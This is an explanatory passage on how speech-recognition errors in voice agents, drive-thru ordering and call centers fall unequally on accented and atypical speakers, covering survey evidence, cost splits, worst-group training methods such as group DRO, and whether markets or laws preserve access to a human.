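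Kristen Dama, an attorney at Community Legal Services of Philadelphia, told AARP that when a client asked whether the agency had processed a request to reconsider an overpayment, the voice agent talked about railroad pensions and domestic partnerships. It hung up on other clients after classifying their questions as answered. Dama says the software has improved dramatically since its launch, but many of her clients have cognitive or mental health problems and need someone to help them work out what to ask.

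KFF Health News reported that McGing, a former Social Security employee calling on his son's behalf, asked a specific question about overpayments and got stock answers. Pressing keys did nothing, and he reached a person only when the system malfunctioned. Former officials said the agency had tested the software under the previous administration and judged it not ready.

These are anecdotes, and they don't show whether the software misheard the callers or had no suitable answer among its 74. The audit's figures cover all callers together, so they can't show whether people with strong accents or impaired speech fared worse. The agency could learn more from the transcripts it already reviews, for example by counting how often callers had to repeat the word "agent".

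The published waiting times have a similar weakness. The agency's main figure is the "average speed of answer", which counts anyone who accepts a callback offer as having waited zero minutes. In June 2025 it was 13.3 minutes, while people who stayed on hold waited 64.5 minutes on average, according to Nextgov/FCW's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). The waiting times also leave out another 25 million calls that year that ended without service because callers hung up in the queue, missed the callback, never got one or found the lines full.

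The inspector general judged the published figures accurate by the agency's own definitions. Common Dreams, citing the Washington Post, reports that an unpublished draft of the audit included a "total wait time" of 46 minutes to more than two hours, which was removed after the agency reviewed the draft.

The average wait on hold fell from 1 hour 40 minutes in January 2025 to 19 minutes in September, but the voice agent may not account for most of the improvement. The number of employees available for the line had fallen from about 4,700 to just over 4,000 by June, and in July the agency began moving about 1,000 field office workers a day onto the phones. The average speed of answer dropped from 13.3 minutes to 7.5 that month. Those workers couldn't serve visitors on the days they answered phones, so some of the burden may have fallen on people who went to an office because they couldn't get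 help by phone. The inspector general didn't audit the effect on the offices.

By June 2026 the agency's commissioner, Frank Bisignano, said that things had gotten a lot better, according to ABC News' *After long waits at the Social Security Administration* (2026). In January, SSA OIG (2026) had still listed telephone service among the areas the agency needed to improve.

### Changing the worker's voice

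Call centers that still employ people to answer the phone can buy software that changes a worker's accent as they speak, so a customer in Texas hears a worker in Manila speak with a more American accent. The economist Emma Harrington told Fortune that labor is easier to trade across borders "when language can be traded more seamlessly". She compares the effect of today's AI with that of an early eBay translation feature, which increased international exports by 17.5%. By the same logic, accent software could help workers in the Philippines and India keep jobs that would otherwise go to voice agents.

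Speech AI also affects who has to adapt. Customers with accents have to change how they speak to a voice agent, while software changes the voices of workers with accents when they talk to customers. Some workers may prefer that to imitating an American accent for eight hours, especially if customers are ruder to people who sound foreign. But the customer never has to get used to the accent, though practice can make unfamiliar speech easier to understand.

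The software can make mistakes because it has to identify the sounds a worker meant before replacing them. If it does this less well for some accents, it will garble those workers' speech more often. Workers hear their own voices, not the altered ones, so they may not know when this happens. If a worker quotes a fee of fifteen dollars and the customer hears fifty, the customer will blame the worker.

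## How the cost is split between customers, workers and firms

Between November 2023 and December 2024, Google sent researchers to three drive-thrus in Ohio and Florida that were testing its ordering software. Crew members listened to orders on a headset and could break in at any time. De Jong, Min and Lai report in *Conversational AI Agents in Drive-Thrus* that most customers liked the system and usually stayed happy when an employee had to step in, unless they then had to repeat or completely redo their order.

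When speech AI fails to take a restaurant order correctly, the customer orders twice, an employee stops other work to listen, and the restaurant pays for the employee's time while the line waits. How much each loses depends largely on how soon somebody notices the failure.

### Repeating, slowing down and giving up

Regular customers in Google's pilots learned to name one item at a time and pause before the next. De Jong and colleagues also suspect that some left out special requests because they doubted the software would get them right. If a customer accepts unwanted sour cream rather than ask the software to leave it off, the restaurant's records show a correct order. The researchers work for the company that makes the software, though they sought out customers who had run into trouble. They give no figures by age or accent.

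In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 people from four US communities that speech software tends to serve badly. Most were Black people in Atlanta, Black and French Creole people on the Gulf Coast, Caribbean and Hispanic people in Miami Beach, or Native Americans in Tucson. The questions covered voice technology in general, such as Apple's Siri, and what people do when it fails. The survey is also part of Siyu Liang's University of Washington dissertation, *Toward Equitable Speech Recognition* (2026).

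| Response to a failure | Atlanta (86 people) | Gulf Coast (61) | Miami Beach (43) | Tucson (25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the words | 87% | 75% | 84% | 84% |
| Imitate the assistant's way of speaking | 16% | 26% | 47% | 28% |
| Ask another person to use it | 10% | 21% | 37% | 36% |
| Stop using the technology | 48% | 36% | 56% | 80% |

Outside Atlanta, where the questionnaire offered more detailed options, 73% spoke louder and 71% slowed down. Slowing down can backfire with a voice agent that treats a pause as the end of a sentence. Some people also change their dialect. "I put on my white voice when I use it," a Gulf Coast participant said of Siri.

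Liang and Wassink interpret the last row as people giving up on speech recognition completely. That may be too strong, because everyone in the survey also reported using voice technology regularly. Some probably meant that they stop using it for that task and type instead. A caller who can't see a screen or doesn't have the company's app may not have that option.

The survey has no comparison group of mainstream speakers, who also sometimes have to repeat themselves to machines. So it shows what kinds of extra work people in these communities do, but not how much more of it they do than others. Recruitment through flyers, online ads and word of mouth may have attracted people with a grievance. The 80% for Tucson comes from 25 people.

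When speech software misunderstands someone, some of the extra work falls to other people. *Understanding the Impacts of Language Technologies' Performance Disparities* (Cunningham, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 19 speakers of African American English. One had bought a Google Home speaker but left a daughter to talk to it, "because it never understands". Another, who interviews Black patients for research, has to correct the automatic transcripts by hand, which makes the research take longer.

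Fixing the software could further burden the people it serves badly. Researchers often recommend collecting more recordings of these groups, and 76% of the people Liang and Wassink surveyed said they would provide voice samples. One added, "I feel I should be compensated." About 63% said they would pay for a service that understood them better, which mainstream speakers already get at no extra charge.

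### Self-blame

Many participants in the four-community survey knew that the software had not been designed for people like them, but some blamed themselves anyway. A Tucson participant's first thought was always "what am I doing wrong". An Atlanta participant said, "I feel inadequate speaking my own first language." The Gulf Coast group expressed the most self-blame and was the most likely to keep using the technology. Customers who blame themselves for a mistake have little reason to complain, so the company may never hear about it.

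An earlier study, *I don't Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021), found less self-blame. The researchers asked 30 Black Americans to keep a diary of their experiences with voice technology for two weeks. Most blamed the technology for errors, while five blamed how they had spoken. Twenty-eight of the 30 (93%) had changed the way they talk to get better results. That figure can't be generalized to all Black users, because the researchers had screened 1,865 people and selected only participants who already believed that their speech caused errors.

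Neither study can show whether the errors themselves cause the bad feelings. Wenzel et al. (2023) tested this with 54 Black and 54 white regular users of voice technology. Each participant asked a voice assistant for things like the weather or a song over a video call. The assistant was really a researcher playing prepared replies. A randomly chosen half of the participants received wrong replies 35.7% of the time, and the rest 7.1% of the time.

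Compared with white participants, Black participants became more self-conscious and had lower mood and self-esteem when the assistant made more errors. Black participants' average rating of the assistant fell from 5.30 to 4.46 with the higher error rate. White participants' average rating rose from 4.77 to 5.06, a difference that could easily be chance.

So the same number of errors can harm one group more than another, and the gap in error rates may understate the gap in harm. But Wenzel et al. measured feelings right after one session, so it isn't clear how long the effect lasts. They also based the higher error rate on the 2020 audit's word error rate for Black speakers, although an assistant can often reply correctly after mishearing a word.

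One partial remedy is for the software to accept the blame. Carnegie Mellon University, where the researchers work, describes a strategy called "blame redirection", in which the assistant explains the error without faulting the user. A drive-thru could replace "Please speak clearly" with "It's noisy on this line, and I missed the last item." The customer would still have to repeat the order, but might feel less embarrassed.

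### Employees who listen in

The 18 crew members and managers whom de Jong and colleagues interviewed generally thought the software helped, especially on understaffed night shifts. Erika Burkhardt, chief legal officer of Taco Bell's parent company, Yum Brands, said that voice AI makes the job easier and that more workers are staying as a result, PYMNTS reported. The supplier, Omilia, has described "early signs" of lower turnover at the restaurants using its software.

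The claim that the software reduces resignations is plausible, since taking orders on a headset during the dinner rush is hard work. But it comes from the company and its supplier, who describe "early signs" without giving a figure. Workers in US restaurants and hotels quit at a rate of 3.5% a month in August. At that rate, a restaurant with 30 employees might have 12 or 13 resignations a year. If the software prevented a tenth of them, each restaurant would have about one fewer a year, which a good manager or a weak job market could also explain. Yum could test the claim by comparing resignations at restaurants that got the software early with those at similar restaurants still waiting for it.

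Fewer workers quitting doesn't mean the errors have gone away, because taking calls also gets easier when customers repeat themselves to a machine instead of to an employee.

### Employees thousands of miles away

At Presto Automation, the remote workers who typed in orders did much of the repair work. Even with their help, restaurant staff had to take over about 15% of orders on average, the company told investors in a December 2023 *Form 8-K* (2023). At the locations piloting its more advanced version, people supervised even the orders that the software entered by itself. The Star's *AI-powered drive-thru is actually run almost entirely by humans* (2023) reported that more than 70% of orders had remote help. That was right for the pilot locations but too low for the others, where remote workers still entered every order.

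The SEC order quotes a 2022 message in which a Presto executive wrote that with humans in the loop, "accuracy is not a major concern". In effect, the company was paying remote workers to make up for its software's errors, and restaurants and customers noticed fewer of them.

The remote workers couldn't catch every error because they worked from the software's transcript. They could probably make sense of a garbled transcript, but a plausible mistake such as "and sour cream" for "no sour cream" would still have reached the customer. Presto hasn't said how many corrections they made, or whether they made more for customers with some accents.

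### Call center workers and angry callers

When a phone system handles the easy calls, employees get the hard ones. Sean O'Brady, a McMaster University professor who studies call center unions, says that companies now make it harder to reach a person, so callers are angrier when they get through. He told Isaacs (*Angry callers, complex calls*, 2026) that many call center workers are on medication and that more of them are taking stress leave.

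A South Korean union federation surveyed 168 call center workers in late 2025, according to Lee (2026), in *S. Korea*. After AI arrived, the average number of complaints each worker handled per day rose 18%, from 8.55 to 10.08, and 63% of workers had handled complaints about the AI itself. In a separate survey of 706 people who had used such systems, 54% were dissatisfied and 18% satisfied.

The federation has an interest in these results, and it seems to have relied on workers' memories of how many complaints they used to get. Some of the 168 worked at centers without AI, so the figures on AI's effects probably come from fewer people. The survey also counted complaints of every kind, so some may be about long waits or a system that had no answer, rather than misheard words.

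Much of the American evidence has the same problem. The Communications Workers of America (CWA) reported that most of the nearly 3,000 call center members surveyed in 2023 said AI tools had sped up their work and increased stress without improving service. But many of those tools take notes, make schedules or monitor employees, and don't talk to customers. Ameenah Salaam told the Senate on the union's behalf that it ran the survey with Cornell and McMaster, O'Brady's university, so O'Brady's account and the union's aren't entirely independent.

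AI can also make it easier to help an annoyed caller. Armen Kirakosian, a call center agent in Athens, told AP News (*AI shakes up the call center industry*, 2025) that he no longer takes notes by hand and often knows a customer's problem before saying hello. Many employers use the time saved to give workers more to do. In a survey by the research firm Gartner (2026), 85% of customer service managers were adding tasks to frontline jobs.

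Employers may also judge how politely workers treat customers whom the software has annoyed. Burger King is testing headsets in 500 US restaurants that can track words such as "please" and "thank you" and share the results with managers, Durbin reports in *Burger King tests OpenAI-powered headsets* (2026). The company says it isn't scoring individuals. But the headsets could miss a "thank you" from an employee whose accent they transcribe badly, so a worker who helps customers with one system's errors could also be recorded inaccurately by another.

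### What firms pay for

When a customer brings a wrong order back to the window, the restaurant has to refund it or remake it, and the line slows down. If the customer drives home and scrapes off the unwanted sour cream instead, the restaurant keeps the full price and the customer absorbs the error.

Some vendors look for mistakes that customers don't report. Arc, which sells drive-thru software, says its system gets more than 95% of orders right on its own. Arc checks both whether the AI finished the order without human help and whether the food matched what the customer asked for, according to Fortune (2026). The second check can find unreported mistakes, but neither check counts how many times the customer had to repeat the order.

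Arc also says that customers' bills rise by 4% to 5%, because the software is better at suggesting extras. For a restaurant that takes 1,000 orders at $10 each, that is $400 to $500 in extra sales. If 50 of the orders are wrong and 20 of those customers come back for replacement meals that cost the restaurant $3 each, it loses $60. The other 30 customers bear the cost of their wrong orders, and the restaurant probably still makes more money. Employees make mistakes too, so some of the 50 errors would have happened anyway.

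Losing two regulars who each spend $10 twice a month would cost the restaurant $480 a year in sales, which would cancel out the gain. The restaurant might never connect their absence with the software.

A bad experience on the phone can also reduce the savings from automation. In another Gartner survey (2026), only 27% of customers said they would try a customer service chatbot again after a negative experience. The question was about chatbots in general, and people often do things they tell surveys they won't. But if the rest insist on speaking to a person next time, the company pays staff to take those calls without knowing that its earlier failure caused them. Commonwealth Bank reversed its job cuts only after its union objected.

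### A thousand calls

Suppose a company gets 1,000 calls, 900 from people its software understands well and 100 from people it understands less well. The software fails on 5% of the first group's calls and 15% of the second group's, which makes 45 and 15 failures. The second group makes 10% of the calls but has 25% of the failures.

The failures also take time to repair, and how much depends on how the company has set up its phone line. Suppose every caller whose call fails spends 3 minutes repeating and correcting. Two thirds then wait 5 minutes for an employee and talk with one for 6 minutes. The other third hang up or accept a wrong answer and later spend 10 minutes sorting it out. The first column of the table shows the result.

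The second column assumes that the smaller group has more trouble correcting errors. These callers spend 9 minutes repeating themselves, because their second attempt sounds much like their first. Only a third reach an employee, because the software also mishears the word "agent". In the third column, every caller in trouble reaches an employee after 1 minute, without waiting.

| Minutes spent on the 60 failures | Same repair for both groups | Harder repair for the smaller group | Quick transfer for everyone |
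|---|---|---|---|
| The 900 callers | 615 | 615 | 315 |
| The 100 callers | 205 | 290 | 105 |
| Employees | 240 | 210 | 360 |

In the first column, callers lose more than three times as many minutes as employees spend. The 100 callers lose about 2 minutes each on average, three times as much as each of the 900 callers. Choi, a speech researcher, calls this unequal burden of correcting errors "temporal taxation" in *Research Interests*.

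When errors become harder for the smaller group to repair, its share of callers' lost minutes rises from 25% to 32%, but employees spend less time on failures. The company's wage bill falls because the service got worse, so a manager who tracks only staff time would mistake the change for an improvement.

If each call answered by a person costs $2 to $10, the 40 transferred calls in the first column cost $80 to $400. Having employees answer all 1,000 calls would have cost $2,000 to $10,000. Quick transfers would send 20 more calls to employees, adding $40 to $200 and saving callers 400 minutes. The real cost would be higher because a company needs spare staff to answer without a wait. Still, in this example the company could take over much of the callers' burden and keep most of its savings.

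### Which parts of the split have numbers behind them

The failure rates in the example are invented because the measured error gaps come mostly from recordings, not from real orders or calls. The repair times are also invented.

The time employees spend fixing a voice agent's errors would be the easiest to find, since call centers already log how long each call lasts. A company would only have to separate out the calls that started with the voice agent. For customers, the closest measurement is from Intouch Insight, whose drive-thru shoppers finished 1 minute 25 seconds sooner when they didn't have to repeat anything. That difference may overstate the time lost to repeating.

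The number of people who give up is the least certain figure. The four-community survey asked about voice technology as a whole, and the Social Security Administration doesn't count calls as abandoned when callers hang up on its voice agent. The evidence of emotional harm comes mainly from one experiment with 108 people, and the evidence on workers' stress comes mostly from unions and doesn't isolate the effect of speech errors.

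Whatever the error rate, the caller loses more time on a failed call than the employee who takes it over spends on the phone. The caller has already spent time on the call before the employee joins, and both then stay on the line equally long. This comparison leaves out work that employees do after the caller hangs up. A worker quoted by Lee said that since AI arrived, staff spend an extra hour after their shifts just processing calls.

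## Why a better average can leave some customers worse served

Suppose a bank's voice agent fails on 4% of calls from a group that makes up 90% of callers, and on 20% of calls from everyone else. The overall failure rate is 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 20%, or 5.6%. An update then lowers the larger group's failure rate to 2% but raises the smaller group's to 25%. The overall rate falls by almost a quarter, to 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 25%, or 4.3%, even though the callers who already had the most trouble now have more.

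A better average can leave some customers worse served without anyone making a mistake, because developers usually train software to minimize its average error and then choose between versions by the same measure.

### The average and the worst-served group

Write pₖ for group k's share of callers and Rₖ(θ) for its error rate, where θ stands for the model's internal settings. Ordinary training looks for the settings that minimize the average:

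minimize over θ: p₁R₁(θ) + p₂R₂(θ) + … + pₘRₘ(θ)

Training can favor larger groups without anyone deciding that small groups matter less, because every recording counts equally and small groups supply few of them. In the bank example, lowering the larger group's error rate by one percentage point improves the average nine times as much as doing the same for the smaller group.

The alternative is to minimize worst-group error, the error rate of whichever group the system serves worst:

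minimize over θ: max over k of Rₖ(θ)

By the average, the bank's update is better, at 4.3% against 5.6%. By worst-group error it is worse, at 25% against 20%.

Two versions of OpenAI's Whisper show the same pattern in the tests that Ginjala and colleagues ran on volunteers reading aloud.

| Accent | Whisper-medium's WER | Whisper-large-v3's WER |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| Australian | 6.4% | 5.2% |
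| US | 8.8% | 7.5% |
| English | 9.4% | 7.7% |
| African | 11.5% | 13.0% |
| Indian | 13.2% | 19.0% |
| Whole test | 12.6% | 11.0% |

The Indian figure for large-v3 has a wide margin of error, but a company that looked only at the last row would have picked large-v3 without knowing there was anything to check.

There is a reasonable case for accepting the bank's update anyway. Out of every 1,000 calls, it prevents 18 failures in the larger group and causes 5 more in the smaller one. If every failure is equally bad for callers, the update does more good than harm. It does more harm only if a failure hurts someone in the smaller group over 3.6 times as much. In the earlier example of a thousand calls, the smaller group's harder repairs took only about 1.4 times as long per failure, so the update still saves callers time overall. But a missed pension payment could easily do more than 3.6 times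 as much harm as having to repeat a question. The average is a fair guide when errors are minor and much alike, as with burritos, but it can mislead when some callers have much more to lose.

### When badly served customers leave

Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, describe a speech recognizer that works well overall but badly for minority accents. Speakers with those accents run into more errors, so they are more likely to quit. If the developer then retrains the system on data from the remaining users, those speakers make up an even smaller share of the data.

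Their model tracks the number of users in each group from one round to the next:

users next round = users now × share who return + new users

In the simplest version, the share of customers who return is one minus the error rate. With the bank's original system and no new customers, 96% of the larger group and 80% of the smaller group come back each time.

| Round | Larger group | Smaller group | Smaller group's share | Measured average |
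|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 900 | 100 | 10% | 5.6% |
| 2 | 864 | 80 | 8.5% | 5.4% |
| 3 | 829 | 64 | 7.2% | 5.1% |

The measured failure rate falls in every round, although the software hasn't changed.

New customers slow the decline but don't prevent it. If 90 people join the larger group and 10 join the smaller one each round, the groups stop changing in size when arrivals match departures, at 90 / 0.04 = 2,250 and 10 / 0.20 = 50 customers. The smaller group is then 2.2% of customers, although it makes up 10% of newcomers, and the average failure rate is 4.3%. The rate after the bank's update is also 4.3%, so a manager who saw it fall from 5.6% couldn't tell whether the software or the customers had changed.

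Few people would leave a bank after one failed call, so the speed at which callers leave is exaggerated. Whether the measured failure rate rises or falls depends on whether callers can leave. People who rely on a benefits office can't go elsewhere, so they call back. If each failed caller tries once more, the smaller group's share of calls rises from 10% to 11.4%, and the measured failure rate rises to 5.8%. A restaurant's average is therefore more likely than a benefits office's to make the service look better than it is.

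Retraining can make the loop worse. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of equal size that a system served about equally well. Chance gave one group slightly more users, the retrained system fitted that group slightly better, and after 500 rounds the other group had almost no users left. They designed the example so that a model fitted entirely to one group would do no better than random guessing for the other. Accents differ less than that, and better recognition of one often helps with others, so a real speech recognizer should drift less toward one group.

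The researchers also tested the idea on people, though with typing instead of speech. A thousand online workers copied tweets using autocomplete tools, half working on tweets in African American English (AAE). The researchers then used the workers' answers to simulate repeated rounds of training. A method that gave extra weight to the largest errors raised the share of people with AAE tweets who would keep using the tool from 70% to 85%, and slightly lowered it for the others. But the tweets were assigned, so many of the workers copying AAE tweets may not have spoken AAE themselves.

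Speech data can lose a dialect even if its speakers keep using the product. Black users in particular change how they speak so that voice products will understand them, according to Google's *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices*. Recordings from those products therefore contain little natural AAE, and a developer who retrains on them mostly uses speech that people have adapted to the software. Howard University and Google responded by collecting 600 hours of AAE from speakers in 32 states. Howard owns the recordings and decides who may use them.

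### Training for the worst-served group

A developer can aim for the lowest worst-group error directly. The standard method is group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO, which Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, made practical for large models. It works like this:

1. Label every training example with its group. Give each group a weight, with the weights adding up to 1.
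2. Take an example from one group and compute its loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from the right answer.
3. Multiply that group's weight by exp(η × loss), where η sets how fast weights change, and rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
4. Adjust the model to reduce its loss on that example, in proportion to the group's weight.

Suppose two groups start with weights of 0.5, η is 1, and the losses are 0.2 and 1.0. After one update for each group, the weights are 0.31 and 0.69, so the model learns more than twice as much from an example in the badly served group. If that group catches up, its weight stops growing. The extra steps add less than 5% to training time.

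Sagawa and colleagues tried this on photographs and text. In a set of 4,795 bird photographs, only 56 showed a waterbird on land, and ordinary training produced a model that relied on the background. It was right on 97.0% of test pictures overall but only 63.7% of those in the worst group. Group DRO lowered overall accuracy to 93.5% and raised worst-group accuracy to 91.4%. On pairs of sentences, it lowered average accuracy from 82.8% to 81.4% and raised worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7%.

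The method lowered average accuracy by one to four points but raised accuracy in the worst group by much more. At first it made little difference, because large models can memorize their training examples. Every group's loss then falls close to zero, so weighting the groups differently has almost no effect. The researchers had to stop training early or penalize the model for fitting the data too closely. The method also requires a group label for every training example, which speech companies rarely have.

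### What robust training has done for speech

Group DRO assumes that a higher loss means worse service, which is often false in speech. With a common kind of recognizer, the loss grows with the length of the recording. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, trained models on sets of languages and found that group DRO gave Spanish a large weight because its recordings were long, although Spanish was among the languages the models already recognized best. Compared with ordinary training, plain group DRO raised the error on the worst-recognized language in 7 of 14 comparisons and the average error in all 14.

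The corrected version compares batches of similar length and slows the growth of weights that are already large. In all 14 comparisons it did better than ordinary training on the worst-performing language, and in 13 it also did better on average. The biggest gain was for Cantonese, where the share of characters the model got wrong fell from 97.2% to 51.4%, which is still too high for a phone line.

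The evidence on accents is thinner. In *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Whisper and Meta's Seamless (trained the finished models further) on 40 hours of conversation in 26 English accents. The table gives the average error rate across accents and the gap in percentage points between the best and worst accents.

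| Training | Whisper-large average | Whisper-large gap | Seamless-large average | Seamless-large gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 58.3% | 114.0 | 65.3% | 52.7 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 26.7% | 30.1 | 29.4% | 43.3 |
| Group DRO | 33.3% | 37.6 | 28.1% | 36.0 |
| Combined method | 24.1% | 30.8 | 27.1% | 37.6 |

The combined method adds group DRO and two other techniques to ordinary training. Swain and colleagues present it as the best choice, but for Whisper-large it improved the average by 2.6 points over ordinary fine-tuning and did not change the gap. For Seamless-large, one of the other techniques did better alone, with an average of 26.3% and a gap of 28.5 points. The combined method also did not help speakers of Urdu-accented and Indian English on Seamless. Most of the improvement in every column came from training on accented speech, which favors collecting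 recordings over changing the objective, at least when the starting model performs this badly. Forty hours across 26 groups is only about an hour and a half each, so some of the differences between methods may be noise.

### More recordings, and what they cost other speakers

Training on equal amounts of data from each group doesn't necessarily produce equal error rates. *Exploring Gender Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Technology* (2025) found the smallest gap between men and women when women supplied about 60% to 70% of the training data. Training only on one group's recordings can serve that group worse than training on a mixture. In *PAREDA* (2026), a study of accented research discussions, the smallest Whisper model got 12.6% of Indian speakers' words wrong after training on Indian speakers only, and 11.9% after training on every accent.

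Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at what it already does well. In *When Does Fine-Tuning Hurt?* (2026), the smallest Whisper model tested got 62.7% of characters wrong on one set of Cantonese conversations before training on Cantonese and 28.5% after. Across three sizes of the model, the same kind of training raised the error rate on Mandarin by 2.1 to 2.6 points. A lighter method, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original model unchanged, avoided almost all of that increase in the two larger sizes.

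The tradeoff was worse in *Continual Adaptation for Pacific Indigenous Speech Recognition* (2026). With only the text-writing part of the model adjusted, it got 18% of English words wrong and 35% of the characters in Lelepa, the language being added. Adjusting only the part that processes sound lowered the Lelepa error rate to 30% but raised the English rate to 31%.

A developer can miss this kind of damage even while looking for it. *Winning the Leaderboard, Losing the Distribution* (Gündüz, 2026) describes fine-tuning Whisper on 997 hours of Turkish, more than half of it podcasts. The model took first place on a public leaderboard, with an error rate of 9.0% on speech from media channels, against 11.9% for the best unmodified model. On the leaderboard's private set of noisy recordings, its error rate was 12.8%, against 11.4% for an unmodified Whisper. Gündüz had built a private test to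 catch this problem, but its clips came from the same sources as the training data, so it ranked a later fine-tuned model ahead of the unmodified ones.

Another team's test of 100 Turkish sentences under 20 sound conditions supports the leaderboard result. The unmodified model beat every fine-tuned version in every group of conditions. In Kazakh, though, the effect depended on the type of model. The same training made one type 2.2 points worse on unfamiliar recordings and another type 3.5 points better. A vendor that fine-tunes a recognizer for drive-thrus should therefore test it on recordings that somebody else collected.

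### Training on one person's voice

Personalization avoids trading one group's accuracy for another's, because a model adapted to one caller serves nobody else. *Improved Dysarthric Speech to Text Conversion via TTS Personalization* (2025) reports that, for one person with severe dysarthria, the share of characters transcribed incorrectly fell from 36–51% to 7.3%. The researchers supplemented a small amount of real speech with synthetic speech based partly on recordings of the person made before the illness.

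Customers have to supply the recordings themselves, and the amount varies widely. *EvolveCaptions* cites a study in which most participants reached usable accuracy with three or four minutes of speech. In *Adapting Foundation ASR Models to Dysarthric Speech* (2026), one person read fairy tales aloud for 92 hours, with long breaks because speaking took so much effort, then added another 8.8 hours of recordings by correcting the software's mistakes in daily use. In *Idiosyncratic Versus Normative Modeling of Atypical Speech Recognition* (2025), 128 recordings on top of a general model of dysarthric speech gave better results than 256 recordings without it. Shared collections such as the Speech Accessibility Project's can therefore reduce what each customer has to contribute, but the people with the most impaired speech will probably still have to do the most reading.

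### Equal service, or equally bad service

A system can close its error gap by getting worse for everyone, as happened when Ginjala and colleagues degraded their recordings. Making service worse for only the larger group doesn't improve worst-group error, but it may not raise it either. A system with error rates of 2% and 20% has the same worst-group error as one with 15% and 20%.

Minimizing worst-group error alone can also require absurd sacrifices. By that measure, error rates of 10% for the larger group and 19.9% for the smaller are better than 2% and 20%. In every 10,000 calls to the bank, choosing the first pair would cause 720 more failures in the larger group to prevent one in the smaller. Hashimoto and colleagues link their goal to the philosopher John Rawls's view that a just arrangement does as well as possible by its worst-off members, and they acknowledge the old criticism that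 this view is too cautious.

Few companies would train a system that way, and they don't need to. A bank could reject any update that raises any group's error rate by more than a set margin, then choose the remaining update with the lowest average error rate. This rule would block the update with rates of 2% and 25%, and it would also block a move from 2% and 20% to 10% and 19.9%. The rule limits how much the smaller group's error rate can rise, but it doesn't require the bank to bring that rate below 20%.

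### Who counts as a group

All of this requires knowing which group a speaker belongs to, but Hashimoto and colleagues' method uses only the size of the errors. It ignores every training example whose loss is below a threshold and squares the excess above it. With a threshold of 0.5, a loss of 0.4 counts as 0, a loss of 0.7 counts as 0.04 and a loss of 1.5 counts as 1. A group that the model serves badly will therefore dominate training even if nobody has labelled it. Recordings with a wrong transcript or noise from a passing truck will too, and the researchers say that telling these apart from badly served groups is an open problem.

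Another approach is to sort recordings by how they sound and treat each cluster as a group. The survey *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026) lists this among the options when labels are missing. A cluster might match an accent or just a cheap microphone.

Error rates for broad groups can mislead too. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025) points out that AAE varies with gender, region and age. An acceptable error rate for Black speakers overall could therefore hide a high one for rural men. On Meta's Fair-Speech recordings, software tends to make about twice as many errors for men as for women. Herron and colleagues note that the men in that collection are far more likely than the women to be Black, which probably explains part of the difference. A company that responded by recording more men might still record too few Black men.

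Dividing people more finely helps with this but leaves fewer speakers in each group. Detecting a 5-point gap takes about 140 speakers per group, four times as many as detecting a 10-point gap. Picking out the worst of many small groups adds another error. Suppose a test has 26 groups of 35 speakers, and the software serves all of them equally well. If individual speakers vary by 15 points, the worst group will still look about 5 points worse than the average by chance. Herron and colleagues suggest merging very small groups into an "other" category, which produces a usable number but hides differences among the merged groups.

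### Meeting the target and failing the caller

People who build AI systems use "alignment" to mean whether a system does what its users need. The bank's voice agent works exactly as its developers intended but fails at this. It was trained to lower the average failure rate, which doesn't weight failures according to callers' needs.

A target can also measure the wrong thing. If a phone line aims for a high containment rate, meaning that few calls reach a human agent, a caller who gives up counts as a success. In the autocomplete study, people with AAE tweets were more satisfied than the error figures predicted, apparently because they cared more about the tool completing slang than common words, while the training had treated every word alike.

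If a bank has decided that the smaller group isn't worth serving, the agent is aligned with the bank that pays for it, and the problem is a conflict of interests that better measurement won't solve. *Fairness of Automatic Speech Recognition* (Choi and Choi, 2025) makes the related point that technical fairness measures miss the unequal power between the people who set the standard for speech and the people who have to meet it. But most operators don't want to lock customers out of their accounts. They use the average because it is easy to collect, and a better test would help them.

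A public benchmark, an operator's dashboard and a release test with separate results for each group would pick up different problems.

| What happens | Benchmark | Operator's dashboard | Release test by group |
|---|---|---|---|
| An update helps the larger group and hurts the smaller | Visible only if the smaller group has its own score | Looks like progress, from 5.6% to 4.3% | Smaller group's rate rises from 20% to 25% |
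| Badly served callers leave | No change | Looks like progress, from 5.6% to 5.1% | No change, and the 20% stays visible |
| Callers change how they speak | No change | Looks like progress | Visible if testers speak as they do at home |
| The phone line gets noisier after release | No change | Failure rate rises for callers as a whole | Nothing until the company repeats the test |

Benchmarks could detect more if more of them covered accents. The dashboard is the only one of the three based on real callers in real conditions, so a release test can't replace it.

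Testers should record how often they repeated themselves, as in the drive-thru test by type of speaker. They should also record whether they changed their voice, because Liang argues that accuracy-based fairness measures miss that kind of work.

The bank would also need about 1,100 calls from the smaller group on each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in that group's failure rate from 20% to 25%. Playing the same recordings to both versions would take fewer calls, but a recording can't answer the agent's questions. With only 135 live calls on each version, the bank would probably miss a rise to 25% but would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 35%.

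## Whether markets or laws will secure a way to reach a human

A bank that tests its voice agent on different groups of customers may learn that it fails on a fifth of calls from some groups. Training the agent better might take years to fix that, but an employee could help those customers today. The bank may keep an employee available because it fears losing those customers or because a law requires it.

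### Customers who can leave

The case that markets will preserve a way to reach a human is strongest at a drive-thru. A customer whom the software can't understand can try another restaurant, and a chain that keeps people at the speaker, as Chick-fil-A does, can attract customers who dislike machines. Keeping a person as backup is also cheap while the restaurant has staff. If 60 cars an hour come through, the software needs help with one in ten, and each of those orders takes a minute of help, an employee already in the building would spend six minutes an hour on them.

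Phone lines give less reason for confidence. Roughly 70% of Americans find automated phone systems frustrating compared with human agents, according to CBS News, but companies have kept the systems. People choose a bank for its fees or branches and often discover what its phone line is like only when something goes wrong. If other banks have similar lines, switching banks doesn't help.

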